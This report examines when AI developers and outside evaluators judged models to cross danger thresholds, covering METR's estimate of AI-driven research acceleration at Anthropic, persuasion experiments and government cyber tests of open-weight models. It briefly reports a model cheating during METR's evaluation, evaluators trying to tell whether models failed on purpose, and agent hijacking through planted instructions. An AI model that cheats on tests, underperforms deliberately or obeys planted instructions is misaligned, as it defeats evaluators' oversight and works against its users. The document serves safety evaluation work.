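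If the faster improvement was a temporary gain from size, later models should improve at roughly the old pace, but if AI had started to speed up research, they should keep improving at the faster pace. In the spring, nobody outside Anthropic had the later models needed to tell which explanation was right.

Anthropic had also reported that Mythos made its staff about four times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that employees of AI companies have long described each new model as transformative. It guessed, with low confidence, that AI's help was equivalent to all staff working about 1.55 times as fast.

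### Anthropic's estimates from August to the autumn

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company believed AI assistance had made its internal research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its production software.

Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of the company's report, calls that rating unchanged, though METR describes Anthropic's February conclusion as "very low". The blogger also found Anthropic noticeably less confident in the rating, because its best tests of research tasks were saturated. Anthropic could no longer point to failures on those tests, so it had to estimate the pace of progress itself.

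According to Zvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, and at about 1.7 times in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

| Published | Estimated speed-up | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Less than 2 (METR calculated 1.97 from the company's figures) | Anthropic's risk report |
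| 22 September | At least 1.5 | Opus 5.5 system card |
| By 5 November | About 1.7 | Haiku 5.5 system card |
| 5 November | 1.9 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) | METR's assessment |

These figures cover different models and may come from different methods, so the fact that the first, 1.97, is also the highest does not mean that progress later slowed. The September estimate of "at least 1.5" does not rule out a doubling.

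### METR's review of the July judgment

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its first paper of 5 November, covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought they could plausibly have crossed the threshold by then.

METR could accept Anthropic's view of the risk and still question its view of the threshold because the threshold is an early warning. If a company's progress doubles in speed, dangerous abilities may arrive before its safeguards do, but the faster pace does not make its existing models more dangerous.

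The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of this kind. METR's interval for October runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and a method with a margin that wide cannot show that a company is just below 2. "Less than a factor of 2" was true of the central figure, but it would also have been true of a speed-up of 1.2, so public readers could not tell how close Anthropic was to the threshold. METR's criticism of the public report therefore holds even if Anthropic was right that it had not crossed the threshold in July.

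### METR's estimate for October

The other paper, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers a later date and draws on more evidence. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It received benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, staff surveys and data on how much code the company produced, and interviewed about 15 key staff. For the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

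The main public evidence is the AECI. The slope of a line plotting Anthropic models' scores against time shows how many points the company gains per year. METR found that the slope since October 2025 was 1.9 times as steep as the slope before it. METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, with different benchmarks and without certain models, and almost every version gave a ratio of around two, according to Rodriguez.

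After also considering the other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

METR looked for the cause of the acceleration and was confident that it was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. Rodriguez reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have helped start the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. The acceleration also seems to have begun around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, which suggests that AI contributed. METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain.

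METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025 and that AI's contribution grew later. That fits with Anthropic's statement in April that human research had produced the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview. Anthropic could have been right about that model even if AI was driving most of the acceleration six months later.

The evidence from staff was weaker. One researcher told METR that people were finding very promising directions because they could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked. In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these polls very little weight because people had answered them with little effort, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up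 a whole company by the same amount.

Suppose a research project spends half its time on staff work and half waiting for computers to finish experiments. If AI makes the staff 12 times as fast but does not shorten the experiments, the project takes about 54% of its original time (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12). The project is then only about 1.85 times as fast, even though the staff would be right to report a twelvefold gain in their own work.

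METR looked for limits on algorithms, computing power or data that might stop the acceleration within 12 months. It found no significant ones, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of these limits changed several times during the work.

According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the assessment, METR initially thought that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power. After seeing the internal evidence, most of the METR researchers who worked on the project came to think that progress had roughly doubled, but substantial disagreement remained.

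### Two readings of a twofold threshold

Whether 1.9 crosses the threshold depends on what the doubling refers to. The first row below gives METR's estimates. The other two rows are calculated from those estimates and METR's figure of 80%.

| | Low end | Central estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rate of progress ÷ earlier rate | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Earlier rate plus AI's share of the gain | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
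| Current rate ÷ rate without AI | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

If the earlier rate is 1, Anthropic's current rate is 1.9, a gain of 0.9. AI accounts for 80% of that gain, or 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7. Without AI, the rate would be 1.9 − 0.72 = 1.18, and the current rate is 1.6 times that (1.9 ÷ 1.18). The same steps give the figures at each end of the interval, but those figures understate the uncertainty because the 80% figure could be far off.

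The argument that Anthropic has crossed the threshold can start from the first row, where the central estimate of 1.9 is very close to two and much of the interval lies above two. AI's share of 80% clearly meets the policy's condition about automation, and Anthropic can also count progress that it expects but has not yet observed. Zvi quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already, based on her reading of the assessment and the policy.

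The policy also gives reasons to answer no. The central estimate is only 1.6 when measured against the rate expected without AI, as in the third row. Anthropic made the same comparison in August when it said its research was not twice as fast as it would be without AI. The policy's other baseline is Anthropic's fastest past progress without such help, but METR used the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been slower than the company's best stretch. METR's estimate is also for well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall capabilities.

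The third row assumes that research without AI would have gone at least as fast as before. If diminishing returns had slowed it to 0.95 of the earlier rate, the current rate of 1.9 would be exactly double the rate without AI, and AI would account for slightly more than the whole acceleration. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, so even someone with complete access to its records could not verify the assumption.

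Either answer was therefore defensible on METR's October figures. The case for "no" was stronger in July, when AI's share of the acceleration had probably not yet reached 80%.

### How solid is the figure of 1.9?

The philosopher Toby Ord made the strongest objection that Rodriguez found. He argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-time jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds that benchmark progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

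Suppose, to follow his argument, that Anthropic used to gain 10 points a year on its index and gained 19 in the past year, an apparent speed-up of 1.9 times. If 5 of those 19 points were a one-time gain from a larger training run, the underlying gain is 14 points, or 1.4 times the old rate. If AI caused 80% of that 4-point increase, it alone would have raised the rate to only about 1.3 times the old one.

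This objection weakens the benchmark evidence considerably, though 1.4 is still an acceleration. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the analysis that Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR says that the withheld evidence, which outsiders cannot check, made it take the finding of a doubling more seriously.

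Some facts support that trust. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it was not confirming its own forecast. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that donations fund METR and that it takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR's conclusion also went further than Anthropic's public statements.

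METR gives reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it could overstate progress on less clearly defined work. Anthropic's earlier growth may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to a normal rate look like an acceleration. But some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated how much models have improved in practice. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where scores have not risen much faster even though models have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

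### Why released models showed a steady trend

People who could test only released models had much less reason to think that progress was speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration on several measures, beginning in 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In data up to December 2025, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 15 points a year after that acceleration. In data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI put the rise since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. On these figures, progress has been roughly steady since the 2024 acceleration, with no second one in October 2025.

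METR included scores that Epoch AI lacked, from three unreleased models called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training ended in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. The later internal models kept improving at the faster pace after Mythos, which counts against the explanation that Mythos was a single jump and the rate was otherwise unchanged. Zvi notes that someone looking only at public models could argue for that explanation. Infobae reports that adding recent internal models also raised the estimate from the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card to METR's 1.9.

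Another difference is that Epoch AI tracked the best model from any company, while METR compared Anthropic's models with the company's earlier ones. Suppose the best score in the industry rises by 14 points a year, and a company 10 points behind the leader catches up over a year. The company gains 24 points, about 1.7 times the industry's rate, even though the industry has not sped up. Anthropic's acceleration does look smaller when compared with other companies' models. METR says the company may have been catching up, or its models may have been less tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' were.

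The choice of benchmarks may add to the difference. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may optimise its models more heavily for the tests it uses internally, which would raise its scores relative to Epoch AI's independent ones. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check METR's result, expecting to cast doubt on it, but Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli ended up convinced.

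A steady public trend is therefore weak evidence against a recent acceleration inside one company, but better evidence against the idea that the whole industry had already doubled its pace by the summer. Outsiders can test METR's result later if Anthropic releases its internal models. If those models score as well on Epoch AI's benchmarks as on Anthropic's own, the public trend should steepen too.

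Ryan Greenblatt, who studies these risks, had expected a smaller speed-up, forecasting 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. After METR's assessment, he said he had been seriously wrong.

### OpenAI's claim

METR's November assessment covers only Anthropic, and there is less public evidence about OpenAI. OpenAI said in September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". By this it means a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the Indian Express, OpenAI also says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

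The claim is closer to Anthropic's 2025 test of whether AI could do a junior researcher's job than to its current test of whether the pace of progress has doubled. A company could have an AI as capable as a research intern without doubling its pace, for example if experiments took as long to run as before. It could also double its pace with tools that cannot complete a project alone, as Anthropic may have done.

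Outside evidence does little to settle whether OpenAI's claim is right. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release but could not give a firm time horizon because the model cheated. Naam's estimate for work inside OpenAI is in minutes, not days. This does not directly contradict the company, whose definition allows people to guide and correct the system, but it suggests that an "intern" that can finish several days' work may still need frequent help.

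### Anthropic's reply and declaration

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied to METR the day it published. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but thought it "hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as a way to avoid speeding up other developers.

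McCandlish also promised that in the following weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of progress inside the company, its position relative to the threshold, and new steps on safety and security. On 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. According to Rodriguez, the company had not yet announced what it would do as a result and had said only that it was evaluating the implications.

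METR's papers came out five days before this declaration, but three days after Anthropic had warned investors that it might soon meet the threshold. The two judgments were not independent, because Anthropic knew METR's findings before the public did. METR had submitted a full report of about 100 pages so that Anthropic could decide what to remove.

How late the declaration was depends on whether the July judgment was right. If Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, it declared this at least 118 days later, and its August report was wrong about this when published. If it crossed in the autumn, the August report was right and the declaration followed within weeks. METR found only that an earlier crossing was plausible, so either could be true.

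## Cases where only one side made a judgment

METR and Anthropic could disagree about Anthropic's AI research threshold because both had tried to apply it. In two other areas, only one side made a judgment, so we can't calculate a lag. Outside researchers have measured how well models persuade people, but OpenAI no longer tracks this ability and Google's threshold for it is provisional. Government institutes have also tested open-weight models, which anyone can download, when the developers had published little or nothing about the models' dangerous abilities.

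### OpenAI and Google on persuasion

The beta version of OpenAI's framework covered four areas, including persuasion. In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o "borderline medium" for persuasion and low in the other three. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) notes that medium was the highest score that allowed a release. A higher score for persuasion alone could therefore have blocked a model's release.

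OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025. Its revised framework tracks a risk only if it meets several criteria, including that the harm would be severe and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The company said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures may restrain people who use a model to manipulate others, but they don't require OpenAI to judge how persuasive the model is before releasing it.

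Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. They were concerned that people could misuse a manipulative model to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and said the new level applied the company's research on manipulation by generative AI. In a later study, Google DeepMind (2026) randomly assigned participants to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, a model without such instructions, or a comparison condition with no AI. It measured how well manipulation worked and how readily the models attempted it.

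Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its level for manipulation at abilities that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts. The change must also be reasonably likely to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially. It also argues against costly security measures for models that reach the level, because the harm would build up slowly and society could defend itself.

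That argument resembles OpenAI's criterion about immediate or irreversible harm. The two companies may therefore agree that persuasion does damage more slowly than a virus or a cyber attack, and differ mainly on whether such a framework should cover slower harms.

### What the experiments found

UK AISI has run the largest experiments on political persuasion by AI. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. The study appeared as a preprint in July 2025 and in *Science* later that year.

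Extra training for persuasion increased a model's effect on opinion by up to 51% in relative terms, and better prompts increased it by up to 27%. A model that had moved opinion by 8 points would therefore move it by about 12 after the most effective training. Making models larger or tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. These results complicate any threshold, because a developer that tests only the released version may miss how persuasive someone else could make the model with further training.

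*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people who persuade professionally or competitively. It reported four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with a total of 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured each effect against a control group that had chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

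| Human persuaders | Experience or preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | Best of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 past conversations each (median) | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues and researched them for about 8 paid hours | 8.3 | 4.6 |

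The debaters included four world champions, and the best persuaders could win up to £1,000. After the first experiment, 43 debaters returned for coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their results did not improve significantly, and AI still led by 4.1 points.

AI lost its lead over coached debaters only when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. Under these limits, the number of factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, this number strongly predicted how far opinion moved. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well, and participants mostly could not tell when a partner's claims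 were false. AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can supply, and may be smaller in speech, where a model cannot deliver 300 words at once.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the model increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

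Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, and 2,782 replied. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

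### What a persuasion threshold would need

These experiments are strong evidence that leading models persuade strangers in text conversations better than skilled people do. They do not show that a model has reached Google's level, which also requires the model to change people's behaviour in a high-stakes context and make severe harm more likely. The participants were paid volunteers who could give away at most £1.

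Beating experts is also a poor substitute for a danger level, because a model's influence depends on how many people it reaches. Suppose talking with a model lastingly switched the votes of 2 people in 100 from one candidate to the other. If a campaign got 5% of voters to talk with it, 0.1% of votes would change (0.02 × 0.05), shifting the margin between the two candidates by 0.2 points. If the campaign reached half the voters, the margin would shift by 2 points, although the model was no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness for mass influence. A model that argues only as well as an ordinary person could therefore be dangerous if it held millions of conversations cheaply. One that beats world champions might do little harm if few people would talk to it for 14 minutes.

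To say that a model had crossed a danger level, a developer or evaluator would need a threshold that specifies:

- the behaviour that has to change, such as a vote or a large payment
- how many people must change it, and for how long
- the budget and access that the persuader is assumed to have
- what the same persuader could achieve without AI.

One such threshold might be that a campaign with a stated budget could use the model to change 1% of votes in a national election, beyond what it could change with human campaigners. Google's definition includes a comparison with a world without AI but does not specify a budget or the size of the effect. The most relevant result so far for that comparison is that AI's lead over human persuaders was 1.5 points months later (95% interval 0.5 to 2.4). Whether that lead is dangerous depends on how many people the model would reach, which the experiments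 did not measure.

In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o on a scale it later abandoned. The expert study by Hackenburg and colleagues, first released in June 2026, compared several models with people but did not judge whether any of the models was dangerous. The time between the two is therefore not a lag between one side's judgment and the other's.

### Developers that published little

In other cases, the developer did not judge its own model. Epoch AI's review of biological testing found this for four companies, including xAI and DeepSeek. A published safety framework does not count as a judgment, because it only commits a company to judging its models.

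xAI published late. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and put out a model card with results on hazardous knowledge and hacking on 20 August, six weeks after the public had begun using the model. Anyone dating xAI's judgment by its publication would place it after the release, though the company may have run the tests earlier.

Meta published its framework in February 2025. Its model card for Llama 4, released that April, described tests for weapons and cyberattack risks but gave no scores, so readers could not tell how close the model came to any threshold.

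DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and published safety results for it in September, when *Nature* printed a peer-reviewed version of the paper. Those results mostly measured how often the model gave harmful answers and how well it withstood jailbreaks. A model can do badly on both measures without being able to help with a serious attack, so the results are weak evidence about dangerous capability.

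Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at the time, on 16 June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the company reported no results of its own on the model's cyberattack capabilities or safeguards.

The companies may have tested their models and kept the results private, but outsiders cannot date an unpublished judgment. The lack of a published judgment matters more for open-weight models, because a developer cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded, and users can remove the safeguards.

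### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The US government's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. CAISI published its first results, on three DeepSeek models, in September 2025. In December it reported on a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Three more evaluations followed in 2026, including one done jointly with UK AISI.

| Published | Model | Dangers covered | Cyber result |
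|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Cyber attack, agent hijacking, jailbreaks | Best US model solved over 20% more tasks |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Cyber attack | 40% on a set of hacking puzzles (GPT-5: 73.5%) |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber attack | 32% on harder puzzles (GPT-5.5: 71%) |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber attack, agent hijacking, refusal of cyber and biological requests | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 |
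| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Cyber attack | Completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts |

Agent hijacking means planting instructions, for example in an email, that make an agent work for an attacker instead of its user. It is a danger to the person using the model, unlike the dangers that developers' thresholds cover.

None of the five evaluations measured whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. In its biological test of GLM-5.2, CAISI recorded how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models, but a model that answers more often may still give wrong answers.

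To compare models that took different tests, CAISI adapts item response theory, a method from exam design. It estimates the ability of each model (θ) and the difficulty of each task (δ) together, from the pattern of successes and failures. The chance that a model solves a task is then:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5 (3^2.3), so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

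CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only two months. On a private software test that DeepSeek could not have prepared for, V4 Pro scored 44%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's results did not include a judgment about danger, so the comparison covers only general ability, but it shows how much a developer's choice of tests can affect how advanced its model appears.

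CAISI's parent department also has an interest in the outcome. The Commerce Secretary responded to the first evaluation by saying that "American AI dominates". In the V4 Pro evaluation, however, CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. UK AISI's separate tests of GLM-5.2 also produced similar results on cyber attack.

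Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 21% on a test of writing exploits, compared with 57% for Claude Mythos Preview. The results are compatible if GLM-5.2 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

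### Dating an open-weight model by comparison

In July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber attack, the only area the estimate covers. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI calls the gap preparation time because defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

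The size of the gap depends on the test. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short tasks and nearly seven on The Last Ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best cyber models even at release. V4-Pro's gap on long attacks was therefore more than seven months, outside AISI's headline estimate. AISI gives less weight to results from cyber ranges such as The Last Ones because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

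How Kimi K3 compared with other models depended on the measure. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so. But K3 averaged only 17 steps, close to the 16 that AISI had recorded for Opus 4.6, a model five months older. Across 41 tasks, it also wrote no exploit that gave full control of the target, while the most capable models wrote 20 on average. The institutes published these results four days before Moonshot's own deadline for releasing the weights. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the company has since released them.

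A comparison like this can roughly date a capability when the developer has published no judgment. AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on the short tasks, at all four difficulty levels. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber from 5 February 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 131 days later, on 16 June, so an open-weight model with similar skills on these tasks was available by then.

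This figure measures the time between two models, not between two judgments of the same model, so it doesn't show whether Z.ai was slow to recognise a danger. Because OpenAI's rating was precautionary, the figure supports at most the conclusion that OpenAI might well have been unable to rule out High for GLM-5.2 too. The two models may pose different risks even if their capabilities are the same. OpenAI could monitor how people used its model, whereas anyone can run GLM-5.2 privately, and it never refused in CAISI's ten tests of exploit writing.

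AISI warns that its cyber estimate can't be used to draw conclusions about other capabilities. CAISI's results support this caution, because GLM-5.2 matched a model from February 2026 in cyber skills but one from December 2025 in overall ability. Adding four to seven months to the date of Anthropic's biological flag, May 2025, would suggest that an open-weight model reached the same level between September and December 2025. None of the AISI or CAISI evaluations described here tested whether one did.

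## Why developers and outside evaluators reached different dates

When a developer and an outside evaluator judged the same danger on different dates, the gap often came from when each could test the model and what each needed before acting or publishing, and had little to do with which was better at testing. A developer can test a model before anyone else knows it exists, and may have to act on a suspicion that an evaluator could not publish as a finding. An evaluator may need weeks or months to get access, build a harder test or agree with the developer on what it can publish.

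### Access to models and data

Developers usually have better access to their models than outside evaluators do. OpenAI tested Astra over a few days in August 2026 and warned that it might be Critical before anyone outside the company could use it, so no outside evaluator could have matched that date. Internal data can also allow a judgment that others can't yet make. METR saw an acceleration at Anthropic partly because it had scores for unreleased models, which Epoch AI lacked.

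Evaluators who do get early access often have little time to use it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers had only days to study a model before its release, down from weeks. Testers often shared a single, capped connection to the model, so they could not run large tests in time. A rushed test is more likely to miss an ability than to find one that isn't there, so short access tends to delay an evaluator's finding of danger.

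Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, argued that a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests, so release is no longer the important moment. Testing by outside evaluators during training would also bring their dates closer to the developers' dates.

The kind of access also matters. UK AISI can have developers' cyber classifiers switched off, whereas refusals limited what some of RAND's teams got from their model in 2023. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies gave access to their most capable internal models and to the raw reasoning those models write before they answer. UK AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 when it studied cheating in July. Without the reasoning, an evaluator can still count successes but will find it harder to tell whether a model failed on purpose.

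Giving outside evaluators better access does not guarantee that they will agree with the developer. In 2026, METR and Anthropic used the same internal figures and still disagreed about how close the company was to its threshold. According to Zvi, METR's access was also incomplete, because Anthropic held back a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive and METR's staff interviews excluded some topics.

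### Elicitation and computing budget

A tester who gets less out of a model will detect a dangerous ability later. If the ability grows at a steady rate, the delay is:

delay = doubling time × log₂(true ability ÷ measured ability)

In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a tester who brings out only half of each model's true horizon will observe any given horizon 4.7 months late, or 9.4 months late if they bring out only a quarter.

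Developers sometimes use weaker methods than outside evaluators. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives examples. In Anthropic's tests on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24. METR had already got a score of 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The two organisations' scores for Sonnet 3.6 therefore differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic had cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but Stein-Perlman thought the company should have explained why.

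Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman did not think the model was dangerous, but Meta's tests could not have ruled out that it was. Google DeepMind raised its model's score on an AI research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by counting several attempts instead of one. Stein-Perlman picked these cases because they were bad, so they prove that large errors happen but not that such errors are typical.

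Computing budgets affect evaluators in a similar way. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports UK AISI's warning that low-budget tests can make models look less capable than they are, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". AISI also found that raising the computing limit changes how fast the best models appear to improve.

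UK AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which keeps its results comparable over several years. But the limit lowers the scores of new models that could make good use of more tokens more than those of old models that would have got stuck anyway. A fixed budget can therefore make an evaluator late to recognise danger in the models that matter most.

### The burden of proof

A developer and an outside evaluator with the same data can reach different dates because they have to prove different things. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that when a model completes a task, testers know it can do at least that much, but a failure doesn't show that the task is beyond it. A developer that must rule out a capability therefore has to flag a model while its ability is still in doubt, whereas an evaluator that must demonstrate the capability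 has to wait until the model succeeds.

Suppose that testers can measure an ability only to within a factor of two in either direction, and that the ability doubles every 4.7 months. The developer has to issue a warning when the top of the range reaches the dangerous level, at which point its best estimate is half that level. The evaluator can announce a finding only when the bottom of the range reaches the dangerous level, at which point the best estimate is twice that level. The estimate has to double twice to go from the first point to the second, so the two announcements come 9.4 months apart even though neither party has made a mistake.

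The evidence on biological risk fits this pattern. Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 before anyone had shown that it gave novices much help, and the laboratory trial that followed did not show this for models of that generation. It has still not been shown for Claude Opus 4 and may never be.

Developers flag a model early only if they actually require themselves to rule out a dangerous capability. Stein-Perlman argued in mid-2025 that developers' reports mostly did not support their claims to have ruled capabilities out. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic often published strong scores and concluded that their models were not too dangerous, without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion.

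| Developer and danger | Conclusion | Evidence Stein-Perlman cites | Missing explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | o3 close to High but below it | Strong results on four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting | Why these did not amount to meaningful help for novices |
| Google DeepMind, biology | Gemini 2.5 Pro not dangerous | Six multiple-choice tests | How human experts would score |
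| OpenAI, cyber | Models below High | Deep research solved 70% of professional-level puzzles | What score would indicate danger |
| Anthropic, cyber | Dangerous ability ruled out | Opus 4 did better on three ranges than a model that had passed two of them | Opus 4's actual results |

Stein-Perlman overstated the case when he wrote that o3 matched or beat experts on three of the four biological tests. OpenAI reported in July 2025 that even ChatGPT agent, its best model at finding errors in laboratory procedures, scored below the median expert. He also accepted that Google DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to suggest safety.

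OpenAI's general answer to the criticism, given in its documents, is that a high score on such tests does not establish that a model has crossed a threshold. One reader of Stein-Perlman's article defended Anthropic's high bars on related grounds, arguing that tests leave out the long-term memory and continuous learning that real work requires. The laboratory trial supports this defence, but the defence does not answer the main complaint. A developer that discounts high scores still has to say what evidence would change its mind. Otherwise, outsiders cannot tell whether it has ruled out the danger or only judged it unlikely.

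If Stein-Perlman is right, some developers flagged models later than a strict reading of their policies required. Opus 4 is a partial exception, because Anthropic applied stronger safeguards even though the model's uplift was within the range the company had called acceptable.

### Saturated tests

When models score near the top of a test, the gap between developers' and evaluators' dates should widen. A developer can no longer use that test to rule out danger, so it should flag its model sooner. An evaluator learns only that the test is too easy, and must build a harder one before it can show anything more, as UK AISI did with Zero Energy.

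Harder tests also cost more. The evaluation company EquiStamp considered building a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of testing models.

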